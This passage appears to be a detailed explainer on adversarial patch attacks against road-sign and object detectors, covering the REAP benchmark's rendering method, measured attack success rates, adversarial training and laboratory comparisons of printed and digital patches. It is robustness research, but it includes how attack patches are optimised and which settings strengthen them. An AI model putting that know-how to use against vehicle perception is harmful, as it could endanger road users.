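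REAP uses the same α and β for all three colour channels, which stops the patch from changing hue but also means that REAP can't reproduce the effect of coloured light. For example, a printed white square looks orange under an orange street lamp, but REAP draws it grey.

The percentiles depend on the sign's design as well as on the light. On a white sign with black lettering over 15% of its face, using the 10th and 90th percentiles means that β comes from the lettering and α spans the full range from black to white. With the 20th and 80th, both percentiles fall in the white area, α is close to zero, and the formula turns any patch into an almost uniform pale square, which would be nearly harmless even on a bright day. Signs with large red or yellow areas largely avoid this problem, because red paint has low green and blue values and yellow paint has low blue values. The formula could therefore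 make some classes of sign look more resistant to attack than they are.

### Drawing the patch and optimising through it

In the order shown on the conference poster by Hingun and colleagues, the patch starts on the canonical sign, and the software relights it, matches the keypoints, applies the geometric transform and blends the result into the photograph. With small changes of notation, the final image is

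$$X'=T(M)\odot T(\alpha P+\beta)+\big(1-T(M)\big)\odot X$$

X is the original photograph, T is the geometric transform, M marks the area that the patch occupies on the canonical sign, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The image shows the patch where the transformed M is 1 and the photograph where it is 0. The software computes each transformed pixel by averaging neighbouring ones. This gives the transformed M values between 0 and 1 along the patch's edge, so the patch blends into the sign without a jagged border.

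Every step is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in any patch pixel changes the final image. The division in the perspective formula affects only where each patch pixel goes. Once the positions are fixed, each image pixel is a weighted sum of patch pixels plus a constant. If a patch pixel contributes a quarter of an image pixel and α is 0.40, raising the patch pixel by 0.1 raises the image pixel by 0.01.

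An attacker can use the rendering formula to optimise a patch. The detector's loss gives the direction in which each image pixel should change, and the formula converts that into a change for each patch pixel. This is the Expectation over Transformation method with better transformations, because they come from real signs instead of being randomly generated. In their own tests, Hingun and colleagues let the attacker optimise a patch on 50 images per sign class and excluded those images from the evaluation.

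Defenders can use the same calculation for adversarial training. At each step, software makes a patch against the current version of the detector, draws it on the training signs, and adjusts the detector to find the signs anyway. A renderer that produced images but no gradients could still be used to score a detector, but making thousands of strong patches would be far slower. The whole evaluation takes about five hours on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, at one or two images per second.

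Sharing a renderer introduces a circularity that also affects random pasting. An attacker may find a patch that relies on a quirk of the rendering, such as unnaturally sharp detail, and a defender may train a detector to cope with REAP's rendered patches in particular. Detecting either problem requires comparing the renderer's output with photographs of real patches.

### The realism test

Hingun and colleagues compared digitally drawn patches with real ones on a small scale. They took 11 real signs, one for each shape class, to four scenes with different lighting. In each scene they photographed every sign with and without a real patch, which gave 44 pairs. They marked the corners of the signs and patches by hand, drew the same patch digitally on each photograph of a bare sign, and measured how much the drawing differed from the real patch.

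They used the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference. For the geometric transforms, it measures the distance between the drawn and real corners of the patch, presumably in pixels. For relighting, it measures the difference in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the means and standard deviations over the 44 pairs, with the best colour setting for each relighting method:

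| What the test compared | Method | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | Translation and scaling only | 1.72 ± 1.19 |
| Corners | Affine | 1.35 ± 0.49 |
| Corners | Perspective | 1.13 ± 0.41 |
| Pixel values | Percentile method | 0.110 ± 0.034 |
| Pixel values | Polynomial fit | 0.113 ± 0.037 |
| Pixel values | Colour transfer | 0.117 ± 0.035 |

The polynomial method fits a curve that maps the pixel values of a digital sign to those of the photographed one. Colour transfer matches the average and the spread of the brightness values. REAP also considered matching the full histogram of pixel values, but that takes a lot of computing, and it was unclear how to apply the result to the patch.

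The corner results support the perspective transform, though it did only modestly better than the affine one. They are weaker evidence for the mask procedure described above, because the test used corners marked by hand. Nobody measured how far from its real position a patch would have landed using the automatic keypoints.

The relighting methods perform almost equally well. The percentile method's error is 0.003 lower than the polynomial fit's, a difference of less than a tenth of the standard deviation. REAP also tried various percentiles on these same 44 pairs and kept the 20th because it had the lowest error, so the error on new signs would probably be slightly higher than 0.110. The percentile method is still a sensible choice because it is simple and doesn't need a pixel-by-pixel match between the photographed sign and a digital copy.

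An RMSE of 0.110 is about 28 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On the dim sign in the worked example, where black and white are only 0.40 apart, it would be more than a quarter of the patch's range. The same RMSE could come from a patch drawn 0.11 too bright all over, which would leave the pattern intact, or from one drawn too bright in some places and too dark in others, which would change the pattern and might make a detector respond quite differently. The pixel comparison excludes position errors, because the team first aligned the two patches by their hand-marked corners.

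### No detector in the comparison

The realism test measures only how closely corners and pixels match. Hingun and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendices, how a detector performed on the 44 photographed patches and their digital copies. A patch may hide a sign from the detector in the digital copy but not in the photograph, or the reverse. The test therefore supports the claim that REAP's patches look more realistic than cruder ones, but it provides no evidence of level, rank or condition-by-condition agreement with physical attacks.

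If a rendered patch looks like a real one, that is some reason to expect detectors to respond to both in the same way, but detectors can be sensitive to differences that look minor. When the team changed one rendering setting from the 10th percentile to the 20th, the average precision of one detector under attack, averaged over the shape classes, rose from 48.1 to 53.2. A 5-point change is large enough to affect a comparison between two attacks.

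The missing test would take little work, since the photographs already exist. A researcher could run a detector on each bare sign, each photographed patch and each drawn patch (132 images) and count how often the photographed and drawn patches gave the same result. This would be only a partial validation. Even if all 44 pairs agreed, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 6.6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), assuming the four photographs of each sign are independent. Agreement would also mean little if the patches rarely hid the signs in either version. Ranking several attacks would require new photographs, with each attack's patch on the same signs.

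### What the renderer leaves out

REAP does not model the printer. It scales the colours in the patch file, although a printer cannot reproduce some of them and shifts many others by amounts that laboratory studies have measured. The 0.110 in the realism test includes any errors that printing introduced.

REAP also does not model glare. Sun or headlights on a glossy patch can wash out part of the pattern, but REAP applies one α and one β to the entire patch. For the same reason, a lamp post's shadow falling across half a sign stops at the edge of the patch. The blending formula draws the patch over anything in its area, including a twig in front of the sign.

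REAP adds the patch too late for the camera's effects to change it. By then, the camera has blurred the sign through its movement or focus, reduced the noise, sharpened the edges and compressed the file. In a blurred photograph, REAP can therefore draw a crisp patch on a smeared sign, softened only slightly by resizing.

These omissions skew the results in different directions. Accurate colours and sharp detail probably make a drawn patch stronger than a printed one. The percentile method can make it weaker by reducing its contrast on signs that are mostly one colour. Treating every stop sign as 36 inches wide can do either. So a REAP success rate is not a reliable upper or lower limit on the printed patch's success rate.

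REAP is also limited by its use of existing photographs. Yuan and Zhang point out that benchmarks with fixed images make it harder to vary the viewpoint for one patch in one scene. REAP includes near and far signs, in bright and dim light, but they are different signs on different streets. If a patch hides 40% of the near signs and 10% of the far ones, the cause could be distance, or it could be a difference in road width, sign height or background. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows from a few pixels to a few hundred in the car's camera image, but a single photograph captures only one moment of that approach.

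## What REAP found about attacks and about simpler simulations

Hingun and colleagues used the REAP renderer to measure how often a single patch design hides road signs of a given class. They also ran the test in a cruder simulation that pasted drawn signs into street photographs, and the patches succeeded far more often there. Both tests are digital, so comparing them shows how strongly the rendering affects the success rate, but not which rate is closer to that of a printed patch.

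### Six detectors and one patch per class

The team tested three detectors: Faster R-CNN; YOLOF, which finds objects in one pass from a single layer of image features; and DINO, which uses a transformer network. They trained one version of each normally and another with adversarial training, which used signs that carried patches. The three designs date from 2015 to 2022, so the scores reflect older models.

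The attacker wants the detector to miss a sign or give it the wrong label. The attack is white-box, but the attacker makes only one patch per class of sign, such as one for all stop signs. Hingun and colleagues argue that a patch for a whole class is more realistic and more alarming than one made for a single photograph, because an attacker could distribute one sticker design for millions of signs. The attacker optimises each patch on 5 photographs in REAP and on 50 in REAP-S, which has more signs per class.

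The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, the medium one is 10 by 20, and the large one is two 10-by-20-inch pieces. At the benchmark's assumed sign sizes, the large patch covers about 37% of a stop sign and 72% of a square sign. The main results use the DPatch attack, which increases the detector's training loss and so disturbs the predicted box's position and the object score as well as the label.

### Scores on the photographed signs

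These are the false negative rates on REAP, in per cent, averaged over its 100 classes:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | YOLOF, adversarially trained | DINO, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| Small | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
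| Large | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

On the undefended detectors, the small patch raises the FNR by 11 to 18 points. The team does not give attack success rates for REAP, but dividing each rise by the share of signs found without a patch gives a rough estimate. For Faster R-CNN, the estimate is 11.1 divided by 95.7, or about 12%. The estimates for YOLOF and DINO are 19% and 21%.

Attacks succeed more often on REAP-S, the version with 11 shape classes, than on REAP. The small patch has an ASR of 39.2% on Faster R-CNN, 38.9% on YOLOF and 28.0% on DINO. The difference may be partly due to the attacker having 50 photographs per class instead of 5, and partly due to the mix of classes in the average.

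The published text understates these results in two places, so the figures in the results table are the ones to use. The text gives the rise in FNR on REAP-S as 8 to 12 points, but the table shows rises of 30.3 points for Faster R-CNN, 31.5 for YOLOF and 23.4 for DINO. The conclusion states that patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs. On REAP-S, that is roughly true of DINO, but the rate is near 39% for the other two detectors.

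The attack success rate (ASR) varies widely between classes. On Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeds on 89.1% of small diamonds but only 26.2% of circles and 3.8% of upside-down triangles. The averages weight all classes equally. Weighting them by their number of signs would lower the average ASR from 39% to about 32% for Faster R-CNN and 30% for YOLOF.

On REAP-S, an attack can also succeed by causing a fairly harmless error. If a patch makes the detector call a small diamond sign a large one, the attack counts as a success even though the detector found the sign and recognised its shape. The published scores do not separate these errors from signs the detector missed.

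They also don't include a plain patch of the same size, which would show how much of the damage comes from covering part of the sign. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, where they mounted printed patches on a stop sign in front of a small robotic car. At 0.30 metres, their large optimised patches lowered the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, while plain white and black squares lowered it by 0.27 and 0.23. At 0.60 metres, the large black square lowered confidence more than any of the three optimised patches. D'Urso and colleagues restricted their patterns to natural-looking images, which probably weakened them, and they measured confidence instead of missed signs. Their results can't be used to correct REAP's figures, but they show that covering a sign can account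 for much of an apparent attack's effect.

### The same attack on drawn signs

For the simpler simulation, Hingun and colleagues used one clean drawing of a sign for each shape class. They pasted it at a random position in a street photograph and rotated it by up to 15°, without matching the light or slant of any real sign. They optimised a patch on 50 backgrounds and tested it on 2,000 backgrounds per class. They made this comparison only for REAP-S because they could not find standard drawings for all 100 REAP classes.

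These are the success rates of the small patch:

| Detector | ASR on drawn signs | ASR on REAP-S | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 33.9 |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 49.7 |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 28.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 38.8 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 60.7 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 22.5 |

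So the two simulations give different levels of attack success. One likely reason is that in the simpler simulation, the attacker trains the patch on the same drawing of a sign that the tester uses. The background, position and rotation change, but the sign is never faded, bent or hidden by a branch. On REAP-S, the patch has to work on signs the attacker has not seen.

The confidence thresholds may widen the gap. Hingun and colleagues set a separate threshold for the drawn signs so that the detector missed about as many unpatched drawings as unpatched photographed signs. An unpatched drawing is probably easier to detect than a sign in a street photograph, so the detector would need a stricter threshold to miss drawings equally often, and a stricter threshold makes any sign easier to hide.

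Thresholds are unlikely to explain the whole gap. With the thresholds used in the 2022 version of the study, Faster R-CNN missed fewer of the unpatched signs when they were drawn (11.8%) than when they were photographed (16.2%). Yet the small patch succeeded on 49.6% of the drawn signs and only 24.7% of the photographed ones.

The synthetic score also depends on settings that the tester chooses. When the team varied the range of rotations used to optimise the patch, the ASR changed by as much as 20% to 40% for many signs. Two laboratories could therefore test the same detector on "synthetic stop signs" and report very different numbers.

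In the 2022 abstract, Hingun and colleagues wrote that an attack's success in simpler simulations is "not predictive of its actual effectiveness in practice". Their experiment did not measure effectiveness in practice, because software drew the patches in both tests. REAP-S depicts streets more realistically, which is a reason to trust it more, but printed patches could do better or worse than the patches in either simulation.

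### Does the simpler test get the order right?

A test with the wrong levels could still rank attacks or detectors correctly. Hingun and colleagues reject this possibility too. They plotted each sign class by its two success rates and found "no clear relationship" between them. But their own scores for individual classes show a fairly strong one. Spearman's rank correlation over the 11 classes is about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF. (Both are arithmetic on the published scores, with one pentagon score worked out from the average.)

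Patch coverage probably explains much of this agreement. The small patch covers the largest share of the sign, about 18% or more, on small rectangles, small diamonds, squares and triangles. These four classes also have the highest REAP-S success rates on both detectors, so a tester could have predicted part of the order from the sizes of the patch and the signs alone.

The drawn signs also don't show which classes are moderately vulnerable and which are very vulnerable once the attack succeeds on nearly all of them. With YOLOF, the small patch has an ASR of 100.0% on drawings of seven classes, but on REAP-S the ASR for those classes ranges from 25.4% for circles to 89.0% for small diamonds. The drawn signs do identify the classes that are hardest to attack, with upside-down triangles and large diamonds having the lowest ASRs for both detectors.

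For someone choosing a detector or a defence, the order of the six models matters more. On drawn signs, from most to least vulnerable, it is YOLOF, adversarially trained YOLOF, Faster R-CNN, DINO, adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and adversarially trained DINO. On REAP-S, Faster R-CNN and YOLOF swap places with a difference of only 0.3 points, and adversarially trained YOLOF drops to fourth. The squared rank differences add up to 10, so

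$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 10}{6\times 35}\approx 0.71$$

The same calculation gives 0.77 for the medium patch and 0.66 for the large one. The order is partly preserved, but six models provide very little evidence. Six models in random order would give a correlation of 0.71 or more about one time in fifteen. Adversarially trained DINO comes last in both tests by a wide margin, and without it the correlation for the small patch falls to 0.50. The results for the three patch sizes also aren't independent, since they come from the same six models.

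Drawn signs and REAP-S disagree widely in only one case, but it would matter in practice. On drawn signs, attacks succeed about as often against adversarially trained YOLOF (73.4%) as against ordinary Faster R-CNN (73.1%). On REAP-S, they succeed less than a third as often against the adversarially trained YOLOF as against Faster R-CNN. A developer who relied on the drawings would conclude that adversarial training had done little for YOLOF, while on REAP-S it cuts the attack success rate by about two thirds. The drawings would be a poor way to judge that defence, although "not predictive" is too strong a description of these results.

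### Lighting changes the score more than slant

To find out which parts of the rendering mattered, Hingun and colleagues changed them one at a time. Leaving out the relighting step, which fits the patch's brightness and contrast to the sign, raised the ASR by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Changes to the geometry had much smaller effects. These are the mAP scores on REAP-S with the small patch, where a lower score means a stronger attack:

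| Rendering | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Full rendering | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Affine instead of perspective | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Shifting and resizing only | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| No relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |

The 2022 version used a different renderer setting and YOLOv5 instead of YOLOF, but the pattern was the same. Without relighting, the ASR rose from 24.7% to 36.5% on Faster R-CNN and from 44.4% to 52.0% on YOLOv5. With shifting and resizing instead of perspective transforms, the ASR did not change on Faster R-CNN and rose by less than 2 points on YOLOv5.

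Lighting explains only part of the gap between synthetic tests and REAP-S in the team's data, although the team says it is why synthetic tests overestimate attacks. For Faster R-CNN, the drawn signs give an ASR 33.9 points higher than REAP-S, and leaving out relighting accounts for 14 of those points. For YOLOF, it accounts for 23 of 49.7 points. If the effects add up, more than half of each gap must come from something else, such as the repeated use of one drawing or the different thresholds.

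The relighting settings matter more than the geometry. YOLOF's mAP under attack is 41.7 when relighting uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sign's pixel values instead of the 20th and 80th, and 50.4 when it uses the 30th and 70th. That 8.7-point range is about six times the effect of dropping the slant. REAP's low success rates therefore depend heavily on the relighting formula, which the team's realism test checked only against pixel values.

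The small effect of geometry may be specific to this set of photographs. Road signs usually face the traffic, so a car's camera rarely sees them from a steep angle. A patch on a shop front or the side of a van could be far more sensitive to viewing angle.

### Adversarial training

During adversarial training, Hingun and colleagues put each patch at a random spot so that the detector would not overfit to one position. Making a strong patch takes many optimisation steps, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. So they used only five steps at a time, starting from the patch saved in the previous pass through the data, which let the patches improve over time.

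Adversarial training worked very well against the small patch. On REAP, the patch raised the FNR of adversarially trained Faster R-CNN by 0.7 points and that of adversarially trained YOLOF by 1.5. The team concludes that adversarial training may be enough to protect against patch attacks in the real world, but the large patch gives reason to doubt this. It raised adversarially trained YOLOF's FNR from 21.0% to 57.7%, not far below the undefended version's 72.8%. On REAP-S, the large patch still had an ASR of 53.6% on adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and 64.3% on YOLOF trained the same way. The team points out that the large patch is conspicuous, but it can still cause an accident before someone removes it.

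The paper reports that the defence lowers mAP on clean images by about 5 points, but the REAP results show no such drop. Without a patch, mAP rose from 72.9 to 73.3 for Faster R-CNN, from 54.8 to 55.0 for YOLOF and from 68.2 to 74.2 for DINO.

A low success rate can mean that a detector is robust or that the attack failed to find a good patch. The attack uses the detector's gradients to decide how to change each pixel. Some defences leave the detector vulnerable but make its gradients useless to the attack, which is called gradient obfuscation. REAP checked for this by trying other attacks on the defended detectors, using new patches made for each individual sign and patches originally made for other detectors or for drawn signs.

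| Attack with the small patch on REAP-S | Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | YOLOF, adversarially trained | DINO, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch per class | 5.1% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| One patch per individual sign | 16.0% | 28.2% | 2.7% |
| Best patch made for another detector | 7.0% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Patch made on drawn signs | 2.7% | 12.2% | 0.4% |

(The 17.7% for YOLOF matches the score of a different attack, RP2, which was stronger than DPatch on that detector. The DPatch score is 12.7%.)

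Patches made for individual signs did best, as expected, and Hingun and colleagues see no sign of gradient obfuscation. However, patches made for adversarially trained YOLOF had an ASR of 7.0% on adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.1% for patches made for Faster R-CNN itself. A white-box attacker could have used the transferred patches, so the white-box optimisation had not found the best patch available. The difference is small and doesn't prove that the detector is weak, but 5.1% understates what a well-informed attacker could do.

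The last row also shows the effect of making patches on drawn signs, as opposed to scoring them there. Against the defended Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, patches optimised on drawings were about half and two thirds as successful, respectively, as patches optimised on photographed signs. An attacker without street photographs could still make a working patch, though a weaker one.

### A detector that patches seemed to help

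Adversarially trained DINO found signs more reliably with a patch than without one. On REAP, its FNR fell from 9.4% without a patch to 1.8% with the small one and 1.2% with the medium one, and the small patch raised its mAP from 74.2 to 80.6. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to its training patches. It may, for example, have learned to treat an adversarial pattern as evidence of a sign, since those patches were on signs.

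Hingun and colleagues also tested adversarially trained DINO with a patch 50 inches square, which is larger than any sign in the set and covered the signs completely. They report that this patch defeated the other five detectors more than 99% of the time, but its attack success rate against adversarially trained DINO was only 66.2%.

The detector seems to have recognised the outline of a covered sign and then usually chosen the small class of that shape, which made it right on small signs and wrong on large ones. The full-cover patch had an ASR of 2.0% on small diamonds and 94.5% on large ones. On small, medium and large rectangles, the rates were 7.8%, 83.1% and 100.0%. On the 100-class version, where many signs share a shape, the patch's overall ASR rose to 78%.

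Shape is a reasonable way to recognise an octagonal sign, which nearly always means stop, but a circular sign could be a speed limit or a ban on lorries. Shape can't fully explain the results with smaller patches, because the detector had to pick the right label out of 100 on REAP, and its FNR stayed below 4% even with the large patch. The team also says the attack may have found poor patches for this detector.

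### Stronger attacks could change the result

The undefended scores are not the highest that the team obtained. They tried RP2, the attack from the stop-sign work of Eykholt and colleagues, as well as DPatch, each with two optimisation methods. These are the average success rates of the small patch on REAP-S:

| Attack and optimiser | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, Adam | 39.0% | 48.0% | 31.2% |
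| RP2, projected gradient descent | 37.9% | 45.4% | 31.6% |
| DPatch, Adam | 41.2% | 43.3% | 29.3% |
| DPatch, projected gradient descent | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |

Hingun and colleagues used the combination in the last row for most experiments because it performed consistently well against the adversarially trained detectors, but it was the weakest of the four against undefended YOLOF and DINO. An attacker can pick the best method for each detector, which would give 41.2%, 48.0% and 31.6%. For pentagons on YOLOF, switching from DPatch to RP2 while keeping projected gradient descent raises the success rate from 41.4% to 84.3%.

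Comparing the two versions of the study gives another reason for caution. In 2022, the team made a separate patch for every photographed sign and reached an average ASR of 35.2% on an undefended Faster R-CNN. They described this as a theoretical upper bound on weaker kinds of attack, such as one patch per class. A year later, their per-class patches reached 39.2% on Faster R-CNN. For octagons, the per-class rate rose from 2.5% to 27.7%. The detector or its thresholds changed between the versions, so the attack may not account for the whole increase. Still, per-sign patches give an upper bound only if the optimiser finds the best patch for each sign, and the 2022 attack ran for just 200 steps per sign. The individual patches that gave 2.7% on adversarially trained DINO were optimised for only 100 steps.

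Adding random colour changes or noise while optimising the patch made almost no difference. On REAP, Faster R-CNN's FNR stayed between 15.4% and 16.1% at every strength tested. This rules out one easy way to improve the attack, though a better attack algorithm could still be more effective.

Hingun and colleagues say their low success rates may mean that detectors are more robust to physical attacks than researchers had expected, or that existing attacks are far from optimal. They call their conclusion about the defended detectors tentative and say it needs further research before anyone fully relies on it. They also tested only one defence, adversarial training, against two attack algorithms. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) have since tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

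## Laboratory tests of lighting, colour, printing and cameras

REAP's success rates depend heavily on its relighting formula, and laboratory tests can check how well formulas like this model light and colour. The tester photographs a printed patch while changing one condition at a time, then makes the same change in software. In the published tests, software reproduces the effects of size and viewing angle fairly well, but those of coloured light, overexposure and ink poorly.

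### From the patch file to the detector

A printer replaces each colour in the patch file with one that its inks can produce on the chosen paper. The print reflects part of the light that falls on it, and the lens focuses that light, with some blur, onto a sensor that measures red, green and blue. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) then turns the measurements into a picture by reducing noise, adjusting colours, sharpening edges and usually compressing the file. Finally, the detector's software resizes the picture. A simplified formula for one colour channel is

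$$I=C\big(\min(1,\;k\,(h*(R\,E))+n)\big)$$

R is the share of light that each point of the print reflects, E is the light falling on it, h∗ is the lens blur, k is the exposure and n is random noise. The sensor records anything brighter than its maximum reading, here 1, as 1, which is called clipping. C is the camera's internal processing.

REAP's single contrast and brightness values can imitate only some of these steps:

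| Step | Effect on the pattern | Can one contrast and one brightness value imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dimmer or brighter light, without clipping | Scales all values together | Yes, approximately |
| Paper white and ink black | Narrow the range between light and dark | Yes |
| Ink colours | Shift each colour by a different amount | No |
| Coloured light | Scales red, green and blue differently | No, but separate values for each channel can come close |
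| Overexposure | Turns different light tones into the same white | Only if the software also clips at the same point |
| Blur and resizing | Mix neighbouring pixels | No |
| Noise, sharpening and compression | Change pixels at random or according to their neighbours | No |

Suppose two neighbouring areas of a patch give sensor readings of 0.5 and 0.8. If the light halves, the readings fall to 0.25 and 0.4, and the pattern survives with less contrast. If the light doubles, the readings should be 1.0 and 1.6, but the sensor can't record more than 1.0. Both areas then read 1.0, so the boundary between them disappears, and darkening the photograph afterwards can't restore it.

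The camera's processing is the hardest step to model. According to *All You Need is RAW* (2021), a hardware image signal processor (ISP) consists of proprietary units whose behaviour the user doesn't know. A benchmark designer therefore can't write a formula for this processing and has to measure its effects instead.

### One indoor scene under a controlled lamp

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared digital and printed patches in a single indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed the patches on ordinary paper with a standard printer, lit the scene with an adjustable IKEA colour lamp and filmed it with a webcam. They then repeated the brightness and colour experiments with a second webcam.

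The team tested two white-box patches, each made for a detector that is now several generations old. The global patch, made for YOLOv3, is meant to suppress every correct detection wherever it is placed in the scene, so the team scored it by mAP. The local patch, made for YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it hides, so they scored it by the detector's confidence in that object.

Size and rotation had similar effects on the global patch in print and in software. The patch worked better as its size increased from 10% to 30% of the image width. It still worked when tilted up to about 40° around two axes, but failed when turned more than about 20° around the third, which appears to be rotation in its own plane. The digital patch was stronger than the printed one. A tester could therefore use the software to predict which sizes and angles make a printed patch more effective, but not how far mAP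 would fall.

Brightness affected the printed and digital patches differently. The team fixed the camera's exposure to suit dim light and varied the room's lighting from 4 to 61 lux. The printed global patch lost little of its effect in dim light, but at the bright end the image clipped and mAP returned to its level without a patch. The digital patch remained effective over the whole range.

A typical office is several times brighter than 61 lux, so the failure came from the fixed exposure rather than unusually strong light. A camera with automatic exposure would normally compensate. The result matters most when a camera can't adjust in time, such as when a car leaves a tunnel.

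The digital comparison may also have been too mild. Schack and colleagues matched the two tests by overall brightness, calculated from the images. But two images with the same overall brightness can have very different numbers of clipped pixels, so the digital patch may have kept working because less of its pattern had turned white.

Most objects showed the opposite trend with the printed local patch, which worked better in brighter light. These are the detector's confidence scores with the patch in place, where a lower score means a stronger attack:

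| Light | Person | Potted plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch suffered less clipping because no bright spots of light fell on it. The table has no scores for unpatched objects at each light level, so the patch may not account for all of the measured effect. An overexposed face or a tennis racket in near darkness is harder to detect even without a patch. It would be too broad to conclude that bright light makes printed patches ineffective, even in this one room.

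### What the 64% gap means

The study's best-known figure comes from coloured light. With the global patch in the scene, YOLOv3 had a mAP of 0.40 under the coloured lamp and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation. Schack and colleagues call this a discrepancy of about 64%, which is the difference divided by the physical score:

$$\frac{0.40-0.14}{0.40}=0.65$$

Rounding in the two scores probably explains the extra point. Dividing by the digital score instead would give 186%, and the scores differ by 26 points of mAP.

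The 64% figure compares two detector scores. It doesn't measure how much of the patch's effect was lost or how many attacks failed. The patch's effect is the drop from the clean score, which is the score without a patch. If the clean score were 0.80 in both versions, the printed patch would have lowered it by 0.40 and the digital one by 0.66, so the printed patch would have kept 61% of the digital effect. If the clean score were 0.50, the drops would be 0.10 and 0.36, and the printed patch would have kept only 28%. The abstract gives the figure as "up to" 64%, so it is not an average over lamp colours.

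The digital imitation was weaker than "best match" implies. Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of an ordinary photograph of the scene so that it resembled one taken under the coloured lamp. They used 23 images for training, 4 for validation and 1 for testing. Searching directly for the best four values for each image would have been a stronger test.

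Those four adjustments can't imitate coloured light well. In their usual form, they keep neutral greys neutral, so white paper stays white or turns grey, whereas a red lamp would turn it red. Multiplying the red, green and blue channels by separate factors would be closer to what a lamp does. Because the network's remaining error was large, the team concluded that colour transformations alone do not fully capture the lamp's effect. Their experiment supports this only for the transformations they tried.

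The gap also includes the effect of printing, because the team used the original patch file in its digital experiments. A photograph of the printed patch showed weaker colours and softer edges even in daylight.

The results for each lamp colour are more informative than the single percentage. The printed global patch failed when the lamp's hue was between 200° and 300° on the colour circle, roughly from blue to purple. In software, the team saw only slight disturbances, between 150° and 200°. The digital test therefore did not match the physical test condition by condition, because it understated the effect and placed it at the wrong hues.

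### Pasted patches and printed ones on five objects

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, made patches for a model car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They printed them on heavy paper with a professional Xerox press that costs about $35,000, and photographed the objects from half a metre away. These are the average confidence scores:

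| Detector | No patch | Pasted digitally | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The digital patches lowered confidence by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07, less than a quarter as much. The cup accounted for about 90% of the printed patches' total drop over the ten pairs of object and detector. YOLOv3's confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.58 and Faster R-CNN's from 1.00 to 0.85. For the potted plant, the digital score was badly misleading. The digital patch cut YOLOv3's confidence from 0.81 to 0.25, but with the printed patch it was 0.87, higher than with no patch.

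A patch can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the object. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches would have hidden two of the ten (the cup and the plant, both from YOLOv3) and the printed patches none. The attack success rate would be 20% for the pasted patches and 0% for the printed ones, so most of the digital attacks would also have failed.

The choice of attacks probably widened the gap. Biton and colleagues used DPatch with its default settings on YOLOv3 and a version called Robust DPatch on Faster R-CNN. DPatch's inventors had tested it only digitally, so its failure when printed is weak evidence about patches optimised for physical use.

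Biton and colleagues then optimised patches in the physical scene. A projector cast each version of the patch onto the object, a camera photographed it, and software used the photograph to improve the next version. For the potted plant, with a third attack called NAP, Faster R-CNN's confidence was 0.96 both without a patch and with a printed one, but 0.56 with the projected patch, so the detector was not immune to patches in that scene. However, projected light also spills onto the surroundings, so the projected and printed patches differed in more than how they were optimised.

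To explain the failure in print, the team compared digital patches with photographs of the printed versions and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average. This measure is of little use for judging a print, because it counts a change of one brightness step the same as a change from black to white. Even when the team photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under constant conditions, 78.26% of the pixels differed between consecutive pictures.

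On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest single difference averaged 221 between file and print and 75 between repeated pictures. That suggests a real change, but a slight misalignment where black meets white could also produce a difference of over 200. None of these figures measures the printer's effect alone, because every print was also photographed through a lens and camera.

### Does the printer or the camera do more damage?

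Printing and scanning a colour chart comes closer to isolating the printer's effect. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* compares scans of 216 printed colours from a uniform digital palette with the original values. The median error was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. One colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. Average chroma, a measure of how vivid the colours are, fell by about 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

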